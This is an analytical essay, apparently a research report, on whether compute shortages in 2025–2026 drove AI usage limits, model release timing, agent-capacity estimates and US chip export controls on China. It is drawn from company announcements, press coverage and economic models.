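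GitHub's case suggests the opposite. It had complained that a handful of requests could now cost more than a customer's monthly fee, and it reopened sign-ups soon after it began charging by usage. But charging by usage also discourages use, so it would have eased a chip shortage too.

Anthropic's accounts show a healthy average margin. By Kahn's figures, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was 2.35 times as high. Serving costs fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents. The company also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But most of the revenue came from businesses that pay by use, so the healthy average could hide a loss on subscriptions. The most useful figures Anthropic could publish to settle whether it does are separate serving costs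 for subscribers and API customers.

One reader of Beck's essay noticed that providers limit long agent sessions more than single answers, and took this as a sign of strained infrastructure. This is a weak test, because long sessions are also the ones that lose money, so providers could be limiting them to reduce losses.

The peak-hour limits, the API limits and Google's cap on Meta look like responses to a chip shortage. The weekly limits and the block on OpenClaw probably owe more to the cost of heavy subscribers. Anthropic's October change fits this division. The company removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra subscribers but left weekly allowances and prices unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*. If GitHub's explanation of its own two limits also holds for Claude, Anthropic was no longer much worried about sudden load from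 those customers but still wanted to cap what each could cost. If the chip surplus that appeared in November lasts well into 2027 and the weekly limits don't rise, the case that those limits protect margins will be much stronger.

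## Whether capacity sets the pace of model releases

A developer that is short of chips can still release a model on the day it is ready. One rack of 72 chips can run a model with a trillion parameters, and each leading developer had the equivalent of roughly 600,000 H100s or more at the end of 2025. A shortage limits how much of the new model the developer can serve. Suppose a million subscribers would each use 10 units a week, but the chips can produce only 4 million units a week. Without delaying the release, the developer can give 400,000 subscribers full access, cap everyone at 4 units, or charge by use and raise the price until demand falls to 4 million.

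So a claim that capacity slowed a release could be about the date of first release, the breadth of access (who can use the model), the price, or the intensity of use (how much each customer gets). Developers also hold models back for reasons unrelated to chips. Four questions help to show whether chips were the binding constraint:

| Question | Answer if chips were the limit | How the answer can mislead |
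|---|---|---|
| Did access widen when chips arrived? | Yes, soon afterwards | The developer may have planned to widen access then anyway |
| Did developers with more chips move faster? | Yes | They usually have more money and staff too |
| Did the limit fall on the costliest models? | Yes | Those models also lose the most money on flat-rate plans |
| Did the limit outlast a rival's launch? | Yes, because a rival's launch brings no new chips | The rival may draw away enough users to free some chips |

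### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the first model in the company's Mythos class, a tier above Opus, to be released for general use. Customers who pay by the token had full access that day, but subscription plans would cover the model only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits. Anthropic wrote that it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. It said it would extend the period "if capacity allows" and aimed to make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough capacity. By Anthropic's account, the shortage affected people on flat-rate plans but did not delay the launch or access through the API.

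The plan lasted three days. A US government export-control order led Anthropic to suspend the model on 12 June, and it restored access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Subscribers' terms changed as follows:

| Period in 2026 | Max and Team Premium plans | Pro and Team Standard plans |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | In the plan | In the plan |
| 12–30 June | Unavailable | Unavailable |
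| 1–19 July | In the plan, for up to half the weekly limit | In the plan, for up to half the weekly limit |
| From 20 July | In the plan, for up to half the weekly limit | Usage credits only, with a one-time $100 credit |

Anthropic had meant the July period to last one week. On 7 July, Mehta (2026) reported in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that subscribers would lose the model at midnight and that a Claude Code engineer had said it would return to the standard plans when "capacity allows". Anthropic instead moved the cut-off to 12 July and then to 19 July, according to Arkolith's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access Through July 19*. On 18 July it announced that the higher tiers would keep the model.

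Anthropic attributed the limits to capacity, saying that demand had been higher than it expected and that it had widened access gradually as more computing power came online, according to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026). Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, accepted that compute was the original reason for the limits but thought competition from OpenAI had forced the change. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considered in the same class as Fable 5. By 12 July, he wrote, OpenAI was winning customers simply because nobody knew how long Fable 5 would stay in Anthropic's plans. Six days later, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

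The dates fit Willison's account better. Anthropic's only large, well-documented addition of chips that spring was Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre, which the research firm PitchBook (2026) puts at more than 300 megawatts. Those chips were due shortly before Fable 5's launch, so they probably helped Anthropic offer the model to all paying subscribers in June, but they can't easily explain why a cut-off planned for 7 July moved three times in eleven days. A smaller batch may have come online in July, but Android Authority doesn't name one.

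A limit that disappears after a rival's launch may still have been a real capacity limit when the developer set it. Anthropic could have moved chips from research to subscribers, and it had more reason to do so once customers could get a similar model elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have made Fable 5 easier to serve by drawing away some of its users. By August, demand for Fable 5 was weak and adoption was slower than for earlier models, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press article copied to the Link mailing list. Customers were choosing on price and performance.

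Fable 5, the most expensive model, was due to leave the plans, while Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 were due to stay. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Removing it is consistent with a capacity shortage, but a company worried only about its margins would have removed the same model.

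OpenAI had nearly 50% more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, yet it released a comparable model about a month after Fable 5. It was then much more generous with usage. On 12 July it temporarily removed the five-hour limits for its Plus, Business and Pro subscribers, and changed GPT-5.6 Sol to use less of each customer's allowance. Having more chips may have helped OpenAI to do this, as did having a cheaper model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* puts Sol's cost at a third of Fable 5's for similar performance.

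### Who still goes without

Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan lost Fable 5 on 20 July and had not got it back by late November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as standard on the Max and Ultra plans and on premium business seats, but as a pay-as-you-go extra on Pro. The continued exclusion of Fable from Pro's standard allowance is the strongest reason to doubt that chips alone explain the limits. In June Anthropic had cited capacity when discussing Fable 5's return to its plans, including Pro. By late November the spring shortage had ended, the rental market had a surplus, and several rival models had come out. Anthropic was also offering extra Fable use for a limited time to promote Fable 5.2.

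A likelier reason is that a $20 subscription may not cover the cost of serving a heavy user. In a long coding session like the ones vLLM described, a step might have 142,000 input tokens, 96% of them already cached, and 444 output tokens. At Fable 5's prices, that step costs about 22 cents, so the $100 credit would pay for roughly 450 steps. If Anthropic spends 15 cents on serving for each dollar of list price, its average in early 2026, a $20 subscription covers the serving cost of about 600 such steps a month. A programmer who runs agents all day could pass that within a week. The average may not hold for Fable 5, but serving would have to cost far less than that for a heavy Pro user to be profitable.

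On the higher plans, capacity (or cost) affected how heavily subscribers could use Fable models. The half-limit applies to an allowance that has changed several times, and Fable models use it up faster than other Claude models. The Decoder expected regular limits to fall by 33% on 20 July, but Anthropic kept its temporary increase until September. If the old weekly standard was 100 units, subscribers could use up to 75 on Fable 5 during the summer and can use up to 62.5 now.

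### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was much stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in early April 2026. It gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software. These included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*.

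The high price suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to serve, and Anthropic was visibly short of chips that month, so it is reasonable to ask whether security was a convenient excuse. Anthropic's stated reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. In the model's system card, the safety document released with it, Anthropic wrote that it chose to give the model to a few partners for defensive work because of these findings. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction. The decision was therefore a matter of judgement, and Anthropic could also have had other motives.

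The way Anthropic restricted access still suggests that security was the reason. A company that only wanted to limit the load could have sold the model to anyone at $125 per million output tokens and let the price hold down demand. Anthropic instead chose customers by the work they did and required new partners to meet its security requirements. The $100 million in credits was only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year, so the company was not rationing a large amount of computation among the partners.

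Fable 5 provides a cleaner comparison. Anthropic released it on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model at the same price but with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Tokens from the two should cost about the same to serve, so serving cost can't explain the difference in access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that GPT-5.6 Sol did not lead the company to open Mythos 5 to the public. Mythos 5.1, released in September, also went only to a small set of vetted organisations.

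The comparison is weaker evidence about April, because Mythos Preview was a different model and cost two and a half times as much. Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, thought in *Claude Mythos* that the danger was concrete, unlike the vague worry that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. He argued that a general release would have given anyone with a credit card a supply of attacks on nearly all the world's software.

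### Safeguards, chips and the June date

It is harder to say why general access to a Mythos-class model began in June and not in April or September. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made "swift progress" on stronger safeguards. Five days later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Glasswing's extension to about 150 more organisations and said that general release needed robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week after that, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

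Such a system takes more than a week to build, so the statement of 2 June probably meant the work was unfinished. But the Colossus chips were also due around then, and The Next Web noted that the launch came just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Taken alone, the June date is consistent with all three explanations.

Anthropic's actions in the weeks before the launch are better evidence. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also accepted overly broad safeguards, saying it did so to release the model sooner. The software that screens requests passed most biology and chemistry questions, and some harmless coding requests, to Opus 4.8. A company waiting mainly for chips would have had time to make the screening more precise. Safeguards were therefore probably the main limit on the launch date, though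 extra chips may have made the launch terms more generous.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company therefore had enough chips to run the model widely internally, though serving a few thousand employees takes far less capacity than serving millions of customers.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The clearest case of a chip shortage delaying access to a model is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released to subscribers on its $200 Pro plan on 27 February 2025. In a post that TechPowerUp (2025) reproduced, chief executive Sam Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and wrote that OpenAI had wanted to release it to the $20 Plus plan at the same time but was "out of GPUs". He promised it to Plus subscribers after tens of thousands of GPUs arrived the next week, and they got it that week.

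Altman named the shortage, the chips and the date in advance, which makes this a better test than Fable 5, where the explanation came afterwards. In another sign of strain, ChatGPT users had noticed slow replies from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-4.5 to Pro users only*. The limit also affected by far the most expensive model. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Slashdot put at 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July, three months after it launched the cheaper GPT-4.1. Still, the shortage delayed access for Plus subscribers by only about a week, and Pro subscribers had no delay.

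In August 2025, a week after the launch of GPT-5, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models that it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity. If he meant this literally, capacity was affecting when models were first released as well as how many people could use them. But OpenAI had already sold a giant model, GPT-4.5, to a small group at a very high price. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, so he more likely meant that OpenAI couldn't offer the better models to most of them. The remark is hard to check because he didn't name the models. He also had an interest in stressing the shortage, because he was telling the same reporters that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

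His post on X that month listed the order in which OpenAI would allocate its chips: paying ChatGPT users, existing API commitments, better service for free users, and finally new API customers. He expected OpenAI's computing fleet to roughly double within five months. Both free and paying users had received GPT-5 on its first day, so the shortage affected how much they could use it rather than when they got it.

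### Release dates and chip counts

If chips set the dates of releases, the developers with the most should release more often or reach new levels of ability first. The web agency Mostly Serious lists the main releases of early 2026, which can be set beside Epoch AI's estimates of chips in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Releases, February to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | GPT-5.4 (March) |
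| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April, to selected organisations) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Grok 4.20 (March, beta) |

SpaceXAI had about a third as many chips as OpenAI and released a model in the same month. Anthropic, third in chips, was first to a Mythos-class model. Releases therefore did not simply follow the ranking by number of chips. Having more chips may still give a modest advantage, since the table covers only three months and counts releases without measuring how much better each model was. Total chips may also be the wrong measure, because the chips that matter for a new model are those a developer gives to research.

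In these cases, limited capacity had a much clearer effect on how many people could use a model, and how heavily, than on when it was first released. It kept Plus subscribers from using GPT-4.5 for a week, and it was at least part of the reason Anthropic limited subscribers' use of Fable 5. Its effect on price is uncertain. GPT-4.5, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were all expensive when they came out, but large models cost more to serve even when chips are plentiful, so it is unclear from the prices how much of the premium came from scarcity.

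Anthropic's slower growth later in the year is also weak evidence of a shortage. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blames unpopular Opus models, OpenAI's progress and Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic introduced the policy to help detect attacks, so here too a security measure may have limited use of Fable more than a shortage of chips did.

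Serving current models could still delay the next one, because users and researchers compete for the same chips. When Anthropic made Fable 5 permanent on its higher plans, Willison wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training to free enough GPUs. Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and any delay was too small to see from outside.

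## How many agents the chips can run

Limited capacity mostly affects how heavily people can use a model, and agents are the heaviest use. Quartz (2026) cites a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which agents used 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as ordinary chat did. The number of agents the world's chips can run at once therefore limits how widely people can use agents.

### From tokens to workers

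Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, depending on prompt length. Dividing that output by Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second for each user gives the number of agents that could be generating output at once.

An employee works about 40 hours a week and an agent can run all 168, so one agent covers the hours of 4.2 employees. How much an agent gets done in an hour is less clear. At 35 tokens per second, it writes 126,000 tokens an hour. METR, a research group, rates AI systems by how long their tasks take people. In its software tests, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. An hour of an agent's writing might therefore be worth anywhere from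 about an eighth of an hour to a little more than an hour of a person's work.

| Input per request (tokens) | Agents writing at once | Full-time workers, if an hour's work takes 126,000 tokens | Full-time workers, if it takes 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 570 million | 2.4 billion | 300 million |
| 25,000 | 170 million | 720 million | 90 million |
| 128,000 | 14 million | 60 million | 8 million |

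Every row is for the same 3.4 million chips, but the largest number of workers is about 300 times the smallest. The figures also depend on several assumptions.

Agents spend part of their time waiting for a program to compile, a test to finish or a web page to load. Chips can serve other agents in the meantime, so if agents wait half the time, twice as many can run. The total work stays the same because it depends on the number of tokens. Waiting sessions still take up memory, but at about 2,600 long sessions per rack, 48,000 racks could hold at least 125 million, nearly nine times the number that could generate tokens at once.

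Caching could make the bottom row several times higher, because agents resend mostly the same text with each request. But the best closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would lower every row.

The table covers about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so counting every chip would raise its figures up to 2.5-fold. But most chips are used for research, recommendations and other work. If only a fifth of all computing power serves paying customers, the two corrections together halve every figure in the table.

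The last assumption is that the agents' work is good enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Poor work uses up capacity, since an agent whose results are rejected half the time needs twice as many tokens for each accepted result. So the table shows the hours of work agents could attempt, which is more than the hours of human work they could replace.

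### Other estimates

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate covers only OpenAI. It estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips, enough for 10–100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it estimated that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for API traffic, comes to about 20 trillion tokens. Its median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

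Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would match a day's thinking by 80 million people. The METR tasks imply that a person's workday of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides total computing power by a guess at the power of the human brain, would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers.

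Two later estimates cover the whole world. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post from March, put the figure at 6.8 million agents that work a 40-hour week without waiting for instructions, close to the lowest figure in the table above. In October, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), written for Epoch AI, estimated how many chips manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33–171 million agents running at once on the leading models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

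With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. The May figures give a similar number, since the 170 million agents in the middle row of the table would reach about 2 billion by the end of 2027 if they grew 3.4-fold a year for two years. The choice of model changes the estimate by a factor of 11 to 58, and slow data centre construction could delay reaching any of these numbers.

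A developer could also run fewer agents much faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, expected a leading company to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, mostly on specialised chips, using only 6% of its computing power. By simple multiplication, they would match 50 million people. Fast copies may be more useful than a larger number of slow ones, because many projects are hard to split up. Epoch AI's economists argue that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work.

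### Ord's argument about the first copies

The number of agents falls when each one needs more inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, applied this to the arrival of a very capable model. Training such a model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can then use to run it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated that they could run millions of copies. If the model's ability comes from its training, all of those copies can start work on the first day.

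Suppose instead that the model reaches the same ability only by using 100 times as much inference on each task. The chips can then run 1% as many copies. Alternatively, the developer could run all the copies at 1% of the speed, for the same total output. Amodei puts the speed of AI at 10 to 100 times that of a person, so the slowed copies would work at human speed at best.

The same reasoning applies to cost. Each tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to run, so the first system that does a job as well as a person may cost more than employing the person. Ord thinks this could give policymakers and safety researchers time to study such systems before the systems change the economy. A high cost would also weaken a feedback loop in which a developer spends the profits from its AI workers on chips to run more of them.

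How long this period lasts depends on how quickly the extra inference gets cheaper:

| Basis for the rate | Fall in cost per year | Time to make up 100 times the inference | Time to make up 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and better chips only | 4.6-fold | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Average price of a fixed test score | 13-fold | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| Price just after a model first reaches the score | 75-fold | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |

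The 4.6-fold rate is the one-year growth in the world's capacity for agent work from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used here as a proxy for a fall in cost. The 75-fold rate doesn't last, and price cuts that come out of a developer's margin don't free any chips, so the true delay for 100 times the inference is probably closer to two years than to one. A factor of 100 is also more than recent models need. Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much per task at its highest setting as at its lowest, and Ord's own comparison of Claude models involved chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

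Developers can shorten the delay through distillation, which trains a model to produce directly the answers that a model reached earlier with much more computation. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an earlier one, o1. If a developer repeats this, tasks that needed long chains of thought come to need short ones, and the number of copies the chips can run recovers. Ord therefore expects the extra inference to have more ambiguous effects when developers use it in training, and he thinks it could bring very capable AI sooner. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost in eleven weeks, a much faster recovery than one would expect from the table, though OpenAI has not said how much of it came from distillation. Distillation also uses chips, which a developer short of capacity has to divert from customers or other research.

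Ord's prediction about cost has not come true for coding, but the gap between the cost of agents and engineers has narrowed. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a debugging task for $1 to $10 that would take an engineer an hour, at $50 to $100 in pay. The best models of 2026 use far more tokens. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power they count served paying customers at current API prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that by the hours a fifth of their agents would run gives $9 to $92 an hour. The top of that range is as much as an engineer's pay. However, an agent may do several hours of human work in one hour, so the cost per task is probably still lower for work that agents do well.

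### What firms use

Meta averages about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, which is what one agent writes in eight hours at 35 tokens per second. The $300 a day that some Apple engineers can reportedly spend would pay for about five such agents on Claude Opus 4.7.

If all 100 million US knowledge workers matched Meta's average token use, they would need about 1.2 billion output tokens per second, or 3.5 billion if they all worked the same eight hours. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which is less than half the average need. So whether the chips could support this much office work depends mainly on how long the agents' sessions get.

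OpenAI's own staff use far more. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to IT之家's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026). In July the median was $162. These amounts are at public API prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits a trend to the same kind of data. Doubling every month for a year would multiply use by 4,096, so the trend can't last long.

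OpenAI's research teams had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The average researcher's use was at least $940 a day, based on the spending figures, so each agent-workday cost at least $300 at API prices. If an agent-workday is eight hours long, that is about $38 an hour, near the middle of the range from Li and Bye's figures. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* that OpenAI considers the expense worthwhile because its researchers ship more code than ever.

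Use is also growing outside OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. Adoption was still lower and more uneven than inside OpenAI. Use also grew among people who aren't programmers. OpenAI's median legal employee produced 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

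Some companies began to limit staff use of AI in 2026. Earlier that year, IT之家 reports, firms had encouraged staff to use AI as much as possible, and some ranked employees by how much they used. This led to "tokenmaxxing", using as many tokens as possible with little regard for the results. By summer the bills were rising, and more companies, including Meta and Amazon, pulled back because they concluded that the productivity gains might not justify the cost. Meta's instruction to use tokens more efficiently after Google capped its access to Gemini was instead a response to a supply shortage.

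### Models in which compute limits automation and wages

Economists have begun to build models in which computing power does the work of people and the amount of it sets a limit on output. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives one of the simplest. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with compute. For each kind of work, ω, Restrepo writes:

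X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) ÷ α(ω)

X is the amount of work done, L is the human labour used, Q is the compute used, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. The total Q across all kinds of work can't exceed the compute available. If reviewing a contract takes either an hour of a lawyer's time or 50 units of compute, then 10 hours of lawyers' time and 500 units of compute are enough to review 20 contracts.

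The equation implies a ceiling on wages. No firm will pay the lawyer more for an hour than the price of 50 units of compute, because it could buy the compute instead. A chip shortage makes compute more expensive and raises this ceiling, which protects the pay of people whose work AI can do. If chip rents doubled, the ceiling would double.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some supplementary work. Output then grows in proportion to compute, and wages approach the value of the compute needed to replace the worker. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, which can happen without a fall in wages. Suppose all the labour in an economy is worth 100 units of compute. With 100 units of actual compute, workers earn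 half of all income. With 9,900 units they earn 1%, though each may be paid the same as before.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call these predictions striking and note that they describe a world with AGI and abundant computing resources, neither of which exists in 2026. The model's limit on total compute is more useful for a period of shortage, because it forces a choice about which work to automate. If one task pays $50 and takes 1 unit of compute, while another pays $100 and takes 100 units, a firm with few chips will automate the $50 task and keep paying people for the other. In Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates how investment in AI leads to automation, the compute needed to run AI can also vary greatly from task to task. So dividing total compute by the compute needed to do an average worker's job, as the estimates above do, probably understates how many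 people's work a small supply of chips could replace at first and overstates it later.

### Whether organisations are the slower part

In these models, AI takes over the work it can do as soon as the compute is available and cheap enough. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. On their view, more chips would do little for a company that hasn't worked out which jobs to hand over or who will check the results.

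OpenAI found that people in the jobs most exposed to automation use AI for three times as many relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs, yet still use only a fraction of its potential, according to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). In a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five US workers said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Alex Martin-Richmond, an economist at OpenAI, told IT Brief UK that there is a "capability overhang", in which many people are still working out how to get the most from the tools. OpenAI has an interest in presenting AI's effect on jobs as gradual. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against overstating the immediate disruption, but also against understating the long-run impact.

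The heavy use inside OpenAI is harder to interpret. It could mean that an organisation that understands the tools can use a great deal of computing power within months, and that other firms are slow for internal reasons. But OpenAI's researchers don't pay API prices or compete with the public for a quota, so outside firms might use just as much on the same terms. Research at an AI company is also unusually suited to agents, because code and experiments give results that a computer can check.

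When Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits in March, an employee expected about 7% of users to hit limits they hadn't hit before. Most of the others were presumably using less than the chips allowed, even during a severe shortage. But the 7% may account for most of the tokens, as heavy users usually do. Organisational limits could therefore hold back most people, even if a shortage of chips limits most of the computation.

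Providers could settle much of this by publishing the share of customers who reach their limits each week and the share of tokens those customers use. Knowing how much reserved capacity business customers leave unused would also help. A better test would be to raise the quotas of some randomly chosen companies and track their token use and the amount of work they finish. If neither changed, chips would not have been the constraint. If use rose but finished work didn't, the constraint would be how the companies organise their work. Only a rise in both would show that more chips would have brought more useful automation. Anthropic's many changes to its allowances in 2026 generally applied to everyone on a plan at once, which left no comparison group.

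## Export controls and scarcity in China

The US government deliberately created a shortage of advanced chips for Chinese AI companies through its licensing rules. According to Epoch AI, these companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI alone used 1.7 million.

### What each limit does to serving

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A limit on TPP slows training and prefill but does little to slow decode, which depends on memory bandwidth. BIS tightened its 2022 limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) but did not restrict memory bandwidth. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese buyers, with low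 TPP and high memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 |

When one user sends 8,000 tokens to a 7-billion-parameter model and gets 1,000 back, the H100 and the H20 both take about 4.3 seconds, although the H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H100 needs about 0.1 seconds for prefill and 4.2 for decode, while the H20 needs 0.8 and 3.5. With a full batch of 100 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and the H100 does nearly seven times as much work. A provider gets the most out of H20s by using them only for decode and running prefill on other chips. With long contexts, decode spends most of its time reading caches, and the H20 is about 20% faster at this than the H100.

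Limits on the number of chips also affect serving more than training. Suppose a developer needs 40,000 chips to train its next model. With 300,000 chips it has 260,000 left for users, and with 100,000 it has 60,000. Cutting the fleet by two-thirds therefore reduces serving capacity by 77% if the developer protects its training run. The developer could split the loss differently, but it has a strong reason not to if it wants to keep up with its rivals' models.

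### The H20 and H200 decisions

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have set up licensing for chips worldwide and controlled the weights (parameters) of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips, so it targeted the features that make a chip good for serving. Washington reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Another rule, which extended restrictions to affiliates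 of blacklisted companies, lasted about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

President Trump then agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The H200 qualifies and the B200 fails both tests. BIS attached several conditions:

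- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.
- Exports may not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that would serve American buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The second condition is tightest when chips are scarce everywhere, as they were that spring.

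BIS had cleared about ten Chinese firms to receive Nvidia's H200 chips by May, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Those chips were meant to go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

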